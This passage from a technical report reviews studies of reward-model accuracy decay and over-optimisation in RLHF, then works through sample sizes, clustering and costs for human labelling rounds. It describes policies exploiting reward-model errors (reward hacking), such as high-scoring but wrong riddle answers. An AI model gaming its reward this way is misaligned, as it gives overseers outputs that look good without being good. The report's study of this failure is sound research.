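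Over-optimisation is a plausible explanation, since the reward and the users' behaviour moved in different directions. But the team reports no human comparisons of version 12's responses, and people can prefer a response without chatting for longer. Emoji use, one of the suspected symptoms, also rose sharply in version 11, which increased depth by 18.2%. The 65% threshold comes from a handful of launches of one product, so other developers would have to find their own. The disagreement between the two kinds of traffic may be a more useful signal, because it was visible before any user saw the model.

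The project's results also support Anthropic's finding that the source of the conversations matters. The team trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test with users, the first model scored 10.6% higher on depth and 1.6% higher on breadth.

### Old reward models on new labels

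*CharacterFlywheel* also comes closest among these studies to providing a decay curve. The team labelled preference data in batches between September and December 2024 and added each batch to the reward model's training data. It then tested every version of the reward model on every batch. The figures below are for pairs in which annotators judged responses to existing conversations.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
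|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The first row shows the accuracy of a frozen reward model, which dropped by 15 points on the first batch it wasn't trained on and then stayed about the same for two months. On pairs that annotators labelled while chatting with the model themselves, the same reward model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, then was 50.0% and 51.3%, so it did no better than chance on any of the later batches.

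Harder comparisons can't explain this. The December reward model was right on 74.2% of both the September and the December pairs, so the later pairs were no more difficult for a model trained on similar ones. The formula from the previous section gives

$$(72.5-57.5)-(74.2-74.2) = 15.0 \text{ points},$$

which would attribute the entire fall to decay. For the live-chat pairs, the result is 12 points.

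These effects are large, but they are not good evidence that on-policy accuracy decayed. The responses came from a pool of policies, and some were rewrites that a model produced from expert-designed prompts. The team also filtered the pairs, for instance by how much the two responses differed in length or number of emoji. A change in the pool, the rewriting prompts or the filters could make an old reward model less accurate even if no policy had changed. A change in what users wanted could have the same effect, since Meta added image generation to the product after the launch. A shift in labelling standards is a less likely explanation, because the team kept its guidelines consistent.

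The sudden drop could also be due to test pairs, or close variants of them, appearing in the training data. A reward model trained on such pairs would do well on every batch up to its own and badly on the next, which is the pattern in the table. The team refers to an evaluation set but doesn't explain, in its account of these results, how it divided each batch.

Another experiment in the same paper gives some reason to doubt the batch results. The team took pairs from user traffic, had three annotators label each one, and explicitly split the data into training and test sets. Training on these pairs raised the accuracy of the same type of reward model from 59.0% to at most 60.2% when the test used one randomly chosen label per pair. In the batch results, adding a batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch by much more, 12 to 17 points. However, the experiment used only a subset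 of the data, and a larger training set would probably have helped more.

In the same experiment, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to as much as 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed, but the gain was barely visible with single labels. A labelling round with one label per pair could miss a loss of accuracy in the same way.

Of these studies, only *CharacterFlywheel* tracks a frozen reward model over successive batches of human labels, but not every pair in those batches comes from the current policy. If Meta recorded which model generated each response, it could use its existing labels to approximate accuracy on the current policy's outputs alone, by recalculating the September row with only the pairs in which the newest policy at the time generated both responses.

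## Controlled experiments with simulated labellers

Human labels are too expensive to collect on every output of every checkpoint, so the studies with people measured reward models at only a few points. In simulations, researchers replace the people with an answer key or a larger reward model, called a gold reward model, and treat the substitute's judgements as the truth. A simulated labeller can judge every sample at every step. A gold reward model also scores each response, so researchers can track the true quality of a policy's outputs directly instead of inferring it from comparisons.

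Researchers have used simulated labellers to study how the gap between the reward model's scores and the true reward grows during training, and whether more accurate reward models produce better policies.

### How the true score rises and falls

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold model and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each fixed proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-$n$ sampling, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

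The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one, and let $R$ be the mean gold score, set to 0 for the starting policy. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the price of KL divergence in the training objective. The slope of the curve is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

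$$d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right), \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at $d = 4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20, where it is 0.90 above its starting value. Continuing training to a KL divergence of about 148 erases the whole gain. The gold score always returns to its starting value at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

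For best-of-$n$ sampling, the curve was $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The team chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then found that it still fitted up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start of training, because it implies an infinite slope there.

One example from the experiment is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which the gold model also scored well, at 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top answer was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The curve describes averages, and individual questions don't follow it closely.

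The team connects the shape of the curve to the two causes of decay described at the start of this report: selection and distribution shift. If the proxy's errors were independent of quality and both were normally distributed, selection would waste part of the optimisation on error, but the gold score would never fall. Each extra point of reward would bring, on average,

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

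points of true quality, where $q$ is quality and $e$ is error. Since the gold score did fall, something else must have been going on, and the team mainly blames responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

### Mean score is not pairwise accuracy

The gold-score curve doesn't show how often the proxy ranks pairs correctly. Its peak can be far from the point where on-policy accuracy reaches 50%.

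Consider the policies to which training with a KL penalty converges, $\pi_\lambda \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\lambda r)$, where a larger $\lambda$ means harder optimisation. For a single prompt, the mean true quality changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[q] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(q,r) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(q(y)-q(y'))\,(r(y)-r(y'))\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples from the current policy. Quality stops rising when this average reaches zero. Accuracy uses only the sign of the product for each pair, while the covariance also uses its size. A few bad mistakes can therefore outweigh many correct rankings.

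In the earlier example of good, plain and flashy responses, the product is 1 when the reward model correctly ranks a good response above a plain one, and −2 when it ranks a flashy response above either of the others. Each mistake therefore cancels two correct rankings, so mean true quality peaks when the reward model is still right on two-thirds of the pairs that mix two kinds of response. Mean quality rises from 0.40 at the start to 0.44 at that peak, and has fallen to 0.41 by the time accuracy drops to 49%. A developer who waited for accuracy to reach 50% before stopping would have trained for too long.

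### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies over-optimised less. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. The distance to the peak depends exponentially on $\beta$, so small changes in $\beta$ move the peak a lot. In the worked example, cutting $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.16 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 70 and raises the gold score there from 0.90 to 1.34.

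More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients didn't follow as clear a pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. A proxy that guesses at random has a ranking loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss only to 0.686, and four passes over the same comparisons reduced it to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The 2,000 figure may not apply to other set-ups, because Gao's team mention that some of OpenAI's other results contradict their finding that larger proxies need about as many comparisons as smaller ones to start learning.

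The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy's score rose less, since it started higher.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an explicit law for the amount of data. If the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true score grows roughly as

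$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

In their model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution, so a comparison gives information only about the two responses compared. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. The returns from more labels therefore diminish sharply. If the formula held exactly and $K$ were large enough, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 11% and the useful KL budget by only 2.3.

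The independence assumption is unrealistic, because reward models generalise from one response to another. The law still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain in experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-$n$ sampling and a direct reweighting of the starting policy. Gao's team found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same reward, so developers shouldn't apply these budgets to PPO.

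### Using one preference model to test another

Anthropic's split-data test needs no gold model. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained policies against one, the "train" model, and used the other, the "test" model, only to score the results.

The two models' average scores agreed early in training but diverged after about 150,000 samples, with the train model giving the higher scores. The team takes this as a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors in the train model. They repeated the test with policies and preference models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger preference models were more robust. Gao's team later found the same with simulated labels.

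This test can only detect errors that the two models don't share. Write the scores as

$$r_{\text{train}} = q + s + e_1, \qquad r_{\text{test}} = q + s + e_2,$$

where $s$ is the error they have in common and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the errors particular to each. Subtracting one score from the other removes $s$ completely. If all the labellers liked confident-sounding answers, both halves of the data would teach that preference, and the policy could exploit it without the scores ever diverging. The team acknowledges that the two models may fail in the same way, so the 150,000 samples mark when over-optimisation became visible, and it may have begun much earlier. The figure also depends on the amount of data, since each model learned from only half of the comparisons.

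### Checking every answer against a key

An answer key avoids errors shared between models, but it restricts the experiment to tasks with checkable answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the study whose reward stayed slightly below true accuracy throughout training, used mathematics problems. At each of 100 steps, its 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. The reward was a 27-billion-parameter model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. The study also checked every answer against the key but did not use the results in the reward.

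The researchers compared two ways of getting this estimate from the same model. One used a trained output layer, and the other used the probabilities the model gave to the words for each option. They calibrated both on 1,024 labelled answers from other language models, then left them unchanged during training. On the policy's answers, the calibration error was 0.074 for the trained layer and 0.141 for the word probabilities. Neither method showed a growing gap between reward and truth.

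The ranking results come closer to on-policy accuracy. When exactly one of the eight answers to a problem was correct, the trained layer ranked it first 59.3% of the time and the other method 52.3%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The researchers also report that a random correct answer outscored a random wrong one 95.6% of the time, but those two answers usually came from different problems, so the figure partly measures how well the judge recognises easy problems. Recognising easy problems doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same problem.

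On a set of hard problems, the reward was overconfident. The judge's average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9–10% throughout that run, which suggests the overconfidence came from the choice of problems rather than from changes in the policy. A developer who switched to harder prompts midway through training could easily mistake this effect for decay.

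The results of the answer-key studies may still be consistent with Gao's curves. The judge was about 16 times the size of the policy and the run was short, so the policy may not have changed enough to expose the judge's weaknesses. Each result also comes from a single training run by a company testing its own judge.

### Does accuracy predict how good the policy will be?

Labelling rounds would be less useful if reward-model accuracy were only weakly related to the quality of the trained policy. Gao's team found weak evidence that accuracy does matter. Proxy reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons tended to be equally robust to best-of-$n$ sampling, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. Later studies that tested accuracy directly have produced conflicting results.

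Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied how many of the comparisons used responses from the starting policy. The rest used responses from UltraFeedback, a public data set. A gold reward model supplied all the labels. The team also made a sixth reward model that ranked every pair as the gold model did but gave scores that were closer together. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each of these six models and against the gold model.

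| Reward model | Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the starting policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Gold model | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

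The two accuracy columns rank the five ordinary reward models in almost opposite orders. A developer who chose the most accurate one on UltraFeedback would have picked the least accurate one on the policy's responses. The paper reports that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses were poor teachers and tended to cause reward hacking.

But accuracy on the policy's responses didn't predict the early gain in true reward either. After one pass through the training prompts, its correlation with that gain was −0.28, compared with 0.83 for reward variance. Much of this is due to the squeezed reward model, which never misranked a pair but had low reward variance, and whose policy improved slowly. This fits the team's proof that the time needed for a given gain grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$. Even training on the gold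 model initially improved the policy more slowly than training on one of its imperfect imitations, though the policies trained on imitations levelled off sooner and could get worse with longer training.

The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence about ordinary reward models. Among the five, ranking by accuracy on the policy's responses gives the same order as ranking by reward variance, so their results can't show which of the two mattered. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94, was an average of variance and accuracy. The covariance formula suggests why, since covariance is the correlation between reward and quality multiplied by both standard deviations. True quality therefore rises fastest when the reward model both ranks responses well and spreads their scores apart.

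### A positive correlation with wide scatter

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024, not the team that studied misled evaluators) found that accuracy does help predict the result. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model then served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairings.

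For each pairing, the team measured how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved. If training on the gold model raises the true score by 2 points and training on the proxy raises it by 1.2, the result is 0.6. They compared this fraction with the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate proxies tended to produce more improvement, but the relationship was loose, and proxies with similar accuracy often led to very different policies.

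Under the simplest assumptions, there should be no such scatter. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, accuracy $a$ determines the share $v$ of each point of reward that is real improvement:

$$a = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{v}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big).$$

An accuracy of 72% then implies that 41% of the gain in reward is real, and an accuracy of 63% implies only 16%. The nine-point fall in the running example would cut the real gain from further training by more than half, if both figures measured true accuracy. The experimental results didn't follow this curve closely. True scores barely fell as optimisation continued with one gold model, but with another they fell for nearly every proxy, including some with similar accuracy. Converting accuracy to expected improvement is therefore not a safe way to decide when to stop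 training.

The team also tested whether it helps to measure accuracy on responses from the language model that training will start from. Doing so raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-$n$, and they conclude that such responses may not be necessary. Calibration error was hardly informative, with a correlation of 0.17 for best-of-$n$ and 0.06 for PPO.

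This seems to conflict with Razin's results, in which the source of the responses reversed the ranking of reward models, probably because the two teams varied their reward models in different ways. Random label flips make a reward model worse on all kinds of response, so almost any test set will reveal the damage. Razin's team changed which responses the reward models learned from, and only a test on the policy's own responses revealed that weakness. Decay during RLHF looks more like Razin's case, because the responses have changed and the labels have not become worse.

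Another result from Wen, Lou and colleagues supports testing later checkpoints. For PPO, accuracy was most informative on pairs in which the preferred response ranked near the top and the other in the middle. For best-of-$n$, which changes the policy less, accuracy was more informative on pairs of middling and poor responses. Pairs sampled from a well-trained policy contain more good responses, so they should be closer to the pairs that are most informative for further PPO training.

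### Benchmarks that fail to predict

Comparisons of finished reward models suggest a weaker link between benchmark accuracy and policy performance. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor to the benchmark that Wen, Lou and colleagues used, lists six reward models built from versions of the same 8-billion-parameter language model. Their benchmark scores range from 59.9 to 68.7, but the policies trained against them with PPO all score between 59.5 and 60.4. Their best-of-$n$ scores range from 51.2 to 53.8. Reward models that the paper classes as "off policy", or that learned from a different distribution of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-$n$ but did worse than the others with PPO.

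*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) goes further and reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse performance by the policies trained on them. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that the best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy rather than the most accurate ones, and attributes this to steadier training with the moderately accurate models. The judges in that experiment were highly accurate reward models, so inaccurate judging doesn't explain the result, though it may still reflect the judges' preferences.

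These findings are hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.61 to 0.75, but differences in the range of reward-model accuracy explain part of the discrepancy. Wen, Lou and colleagues included reward models trained on many corrupted labels, which almost certainly produced worse policies than the clean ones. Among strong reward models, the differences in accuracy are small, and other properties, such as reward variance, can easily outweigh them. A narrow range could weaken a positive correlation but wouldn't normally turn it negative, so the models with the best benchmark scores must also have had some disadvantage in training, perhaps because their developers had tuned them to the benchmark.

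A smaller study shows that reward models can differ in accuracy on unfamiliar responses even when ordinary test accuracy doesn't distinguish them. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary reward models with the scores implied by direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The ordinary reward model was more accurate in 52% of experiments on data like the training data and in 95% of those on other data sets.

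The team then used each kind of score to label responses for two further rounds of training. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model's labels reached a win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4, compared with 11.1% for the policy trained on the other labels. This result is consistent with the argument for on-policy labels, but it is a single comparison between two kinds of reward model.

None of these studies measured accuracy on the policy's outputs during training and then checked whether it predicted how much the policy improved next. Even Razin's "on-policy" figures are for the starting policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* did measure its rewards throughout training, but its result is ambiguous. The policy trained with the better-calibrated reward, which also ranked answers better, solved 76.8% of test problems, compared with 75.5% for the policy trained with the other reward, a difference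 well within the noise. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, so better ranking could not help there.

A simulated study could show fairly cheaply how well on-policy accuracy and reward variance each predict changes in gold score. Researchers would train policies against several reward models, record both measures at each checkpoint, and compare them with the change in gold score by the next checkpoint.

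### What simulated labels leave out

A gold reward model represents a single set of preferences. In Gao's experiment, it always gave the same pair the same label. The team tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier and they went back to fixed labels. Aouad and colleagues did include random labels and found that their law still held. However, this kind of noise only represents labellers who would all agree if they judged carefully enough. It doesn't represent two groups who want different things, such as short answers and detailed ones. A proxy trained on their combined labels may learn a compromise that satisfies neither group, and a single gold score can't measure that failure.

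The gold model also applies the same standard to every pair, whereas a human labeller may skim more after three hours or grow stricter as the answers improve. Researchers could simulate fatigue by raising the label error rate over a session, but they would need human data to know by how much.

The most serious omission is error that the gold model shares with the proxy. In Gao's experiment, both were GPT-3 models, and the team warns that strong correlations between reward models may limit how far the results apply to real labellers. Suppose both models score long answers higher than people would. As training makes the answers longer, both scores rise, and the simulation records an improvement that people would not see. The gold score would then peak later than quality as people judge it. Human labellers can also share errors with a reward model, but two models with similar training have more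 ways to do so.

The sponge riddle shows that a gold model can also be wrong. Out of 30,000 samples, the answer the proxy scored highest described a pothole as a weakness that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave this answer 0.55 and the correct answer, "A sponge", 0.48. A plot of the gold score would have shown the change from sponge to pothole as an improvement.

Researchers can test for this problem with a modest number of human labels. They ask people to compare pairs of outputs from an early checkpoint and pairs from a late one, then count how often the gold model agrees with them at each checkpoint. If agreement falls from 75% to 60%, for example, while people agree with each other as often as before, the gold model has probably become stale too, and the later part of the curve is no longer a reliable guide to what people prefer.

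## How many labels to collect, what they cost and when to collect them

In the running example, the reward model matched 144 of 200 labels at the start of training and 126 of 200 later, a fall of nine percentage points. Even if accuracy hadn't changed, two rounds of 200 labels would differ by nine points or more about 5% of the time. Labels cost money and rounds take days, so developers should decide how small a fall they want to catch before they buy any labels.

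### The precision of a round

Suppose people label $n$ independent pairs and the reward model matches a share $\hat A$ of the labels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of such a share and the 95% interval that follows from it:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat A(1-\hat A)}{n}}, \qquad \hat A \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}.$$

At 70% accuracy, 1,000 labels give a standard error of 1.45 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.8 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many labels.

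A comparison between two rounds is less precise than an estimate from one, because both rounds have sampling error. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2}$, so two rounds of 1,000 labels measure a change to within about ±4 points. A drop from 70% to 67% could therefore be due to chance.

To plan a round, developers choose a false-alarm rate (usually 5%) and a power, which is the probability of detecting a fall of a given size if it has really happened. For 80% power, the number of labels needed in each round is

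$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{A_0(1-A_0)+A_1(1-A_1)}{(A_0-A_1)^2},$$

where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the accuracies before and after the fall. A fall from 70% to 65% takes about 1,370 labels a round. *evalci*, a Python library described in *evalci* (2026), does the same calculation and can also simulate cases in which the two sets of results are correlated.

Noisy labels considerably raise the number of labels needed because they shrink the differences being measured. By the noise formula given earlier, a label error rate of 0.16 multiplies every true difference by 0.68, so a true fall of 5 points in accuracy appears as a fall of 3.4 points.

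| True fall in accuracy | Labels per round, no label errors | Labels per round, error rate 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 60% | 350 | 810 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,370 | 3,200 |
| 70% to 67% | 3,760 | 8,830 |

A fixed number of labels detects a fall in accuracy more reliably when each label goes to a new pair. If errors are independent, having three people label each pair and taking the majority cuts the error rate from 0.16 to about 0.07. Detecting the five-point fall then takes only 1,910 pairs, but those pairs need 5,740 labels, compared with 3,200 when each pair gets one label.

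### Several labels from one prompt or one labeller

The formulas assume that labels are independent. Labels from one conversation aren't, since a reward model that is inaccurate on the topic may misrank several pairs in a row. Labels from one person aren't either, since they all reflect that person's habits.

If labels come in groups of $m$ and the correlation within a group is $\rho$, the number needed grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$, called the design effect. Conversations in the data of Bai and colleagues typically contained about four comparisons. With a correlation of 0.2, the factor would be 1.6, which would raise the number of labels needed from 1,370 to about 2,200.

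Even a small correlation among labels from the same person matters when a few people supply most of the labels, as they did at Anthropic. Suppose 20 people supply 50 labels each, with a correlation of 0.02. The design effect is 1.98, which widens the interval on the 1,000 labels from ±2.8 points to ±4.0. If 100 people supplied ten labels each, the interval would be ±3.1.

Developers don't have to guess the correlation after a round is complete. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the reward model matches label $i$ and 0 if not. Miller adds up the products of deviations within each group $c$:

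$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_{i\ne j\,\in\,c}(z_i-\hat A)(z_j-\hat A).$$

On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. However, the clustered formula is reliable only with many groups, and 20 labellers are too few.

Miller also recommends sampling several answers to each question, which is sensible when a computer grades them at almost no cost. In his example, going from one answer to two cuts the variance by a third. With human labels, the money for two labels per prompt could instead buy one label on each of twice as many prompts, which would cut the variance by half. This makes one pair per prompt the better design for a labelling round.

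Using the same prompts in every round also reduces the number of labels needed, because some prompts are hard for the reward model whichever responses the policy writes. It multiplies the number by roughly $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between results on the same prompt in two rounds. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that accounting for shared questions cut the required sample by a median factor of 2.15. The reduction would probably be smaller here, since the prompts repeat but the responses don't. At a correlation of 0.2, the 1,370 labels become about 1,100.

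Kotawala also points out an easy mistake with three of the five power formulas and calculators he compares, where multiplying the result by $1-\rho$ gives only half the correct sample size.

### Scoring the same pairs with two reward models

Developers need far fewer labels to compare two reward models on the same pairs, as in the test for a stale reward model, because only the pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong can favour either of them. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses this fact to work out the smallest difference that a paired test can reliably detect. If the two reward models differ in correctness on a share $D$ of pairs, and one is more accurate by $\delta$, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is

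$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{D-\delta^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With $D = 15\%$ and $\delta = 5$ points, the comparison needs about 460 pairs. Smaller leads still require many pairs. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) works through a case in which two classifiers disagree on 10% of items and one is two points better. A test of 500 items detects the lead only about a quarter of the time, and it takes 2,000 items to detect it nearly 80% of the time.

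Developers can also save money when comparing two reward models by scoring the response pairs with both and buying labels only for the pairs on which they disagree. When the models prefer the same response, both match the label or both miss it, so the label doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. Of the 460 pairs, about 70 would need labels. If the newer model is right on 47 of those and the older on 23, the newer model's accuracy is about five percentage points higher over the full set. At a label error rate of 0.16, the same test would take about 1,010 pairs, of which 150 would need labels.

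The 70 labels don't give either model's accuracy, because nobody has judged the pairs on which the models agree. Developers also can't run the test until they have a second reward model, so it supplements the regular rounds, which still need random pairs.

### Getting more from each label

Stratified sampling divides the pool of pairs into groups before labelling, for example by score gap, and takes a fixed share of the labels from each. This prevents a sample from containing too many wide-gap pairs by chance, which would inflate the accuracy estimate because the reward model is usually right on them. Suppose a third of pairs have narrow gaps and 55% accuracy, a third have medium gaps and 70%, and a third have wide gaps and 85%. Drawing equally from each group reduces the number of labels needed by about 7%. The saving is small, but stratifying adds no cost and guarantees enough labels for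 a separate accuracy estimate in each group.

Active sampling labels uncertain pairs more often than predictable ones, and the inverse-probability weights described earlier keep the overall estimate unbiased. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) combines such weights with a model's predictions and proves that the resulting intervals are valid however bad the predictions are, though they can still be wide. In a pool of 10,000, if a pair with a 2% chance of selection is labeled and the model's confident prediction was wrong, the estimate moves by about half a percentage point. Since a stale reward model is likely to make confident mistakes, developers should give every pair a reasonable minimum chance of selection, say 5%.

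#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses many machine labels and corrects them with a few human ones. Let $f_i$ be 1 if a model judge picks the same response as the reward model and 0 if it picks the other. People label $n$ pairs, and the judge labels those and $N$ more. The estimate is

$$\hat A_{\text{PP}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \;+\; \lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N} f_j - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right).$$

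The first term is the usual estimate from the human labels alone. The bracket estimates how much easier or harder the human-labelled sample happened to be than the rest of the pool, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that correction. If $\lambda$ is fixed in advance, the combined estimate is unbiased even when the judge is badly biased, because the judge's bias appears in both averages and cancels.

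Suppose the reward model matches 70% of 1,000 human labels. The judge agrees with the reward model on 77.5% of those pairs and on 75% of another 20,000. The human sample was probably a little too easy, and with $\lambda = 0.4$ the estimate is

$$0.70 + 0.4\,(0.75-0.775) = 0.69.$$

Averaging the judge's 21,000 labels without the correction would have given about 75%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows that skipping the correction can mislead on real data sets, because intervals calculated from machine predictions alone missed the true value in every application it presents.

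Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the best $\lambda$ and the resulting variance. In the notation used here,

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat A_{\text{PP}}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(z)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{n+N}\,\rho^2\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $z$ and $f$. With plenty of machine labels, the share of human labels saved is about $\rho^2$. In the example, if 0.4 is the best value, the correlation is 0.38 and the interval narrows only from ±2.8 points to ±2.6. About 1,160 human labels would have done the same.

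Developers estimate $\lambda$ from the human labels. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) reports that tuning it is essentially never worse than ignoring the machine labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives sample-size formulas that reduce to the classical ones when the machine labels are uninformative.

The savings measured on human preferences are moderate. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) used a closely related method to estimate human win rates between language models. The method reduced the number of human labels needed by up to 12.2% with off-the-shelf judges, and by up to 24.8% with judges first fine-tuned on human labels for other models.

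A judge may save fewer human labels when the goal is to measure reward-model accuracy, because it helps only if it can detect the reward model's errors. The reward model itself would be useless as a judge, since it always agrees with its own choice and $f$ would never vary. A judge with similar training could be nearly as unhelpful, even if it predicted win rates well.

Machine labels also cost money. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates 6 cents for a GPT-4 preference label, so 20,000 of them would have cost 1,200 dollars and saved about 110 dollars' worth of human labels. Machine labelling has since become much cheaper: *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to label about 26,000 short comments for 28 dollars, or about a tenth of a cent each. Pairs of long responses would cost more to label. A first round with human labels is enough to estimate $\rho$ and decide whether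 the judge is worth paying for.

### Prices and delays

Published prices for human comparisons are mostly below a dollar. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a 2025 cost of 10 to 70 cents per pair, and each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes to label. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. Some of them were unpaid co-authors, so a team that pays everyone shouldn't count on the low end of that price range.

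*RLAIF vs. RLHF* calculates 67 cents by multiplying Google Cloud's 2023 list price, 11 cents per 50 words, by an average of 304 words. This excludes the cost of training the annotators. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports 6.3 yuan per pair, with three annotators labeling each pair, or roughly 30 US cents per label. Simpler work costs less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, human annotators paid £9 an hour classified short comments for about 8 cents each.

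Even a smaller commercial contract costs about $500,000, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, with weekly deliveries typically spread over six weeks. Calibrating the instructions takes up part of the first weeks, and buyers often discard more of the early batches than of later ones. Mathematics and coding specialists have to be booked weeks ahead. Lambert doesn't say how many comparisons the contract covers, so the price per label can't be calculated.

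Estimates of what Meta spent are even rougher. In a blog post on the release of *Llama 2*, Lambert guessed from market rates that the preference data had cost millions of dollars. His figures conflict, ranging from more than $8 million to about $25 million, and in a correction he says that one estimate was off by a factor of two because he had counted prompts instead of comparisons. None of these figures comes from Meta. They also cover training data, which requires far more labels than measurement does.

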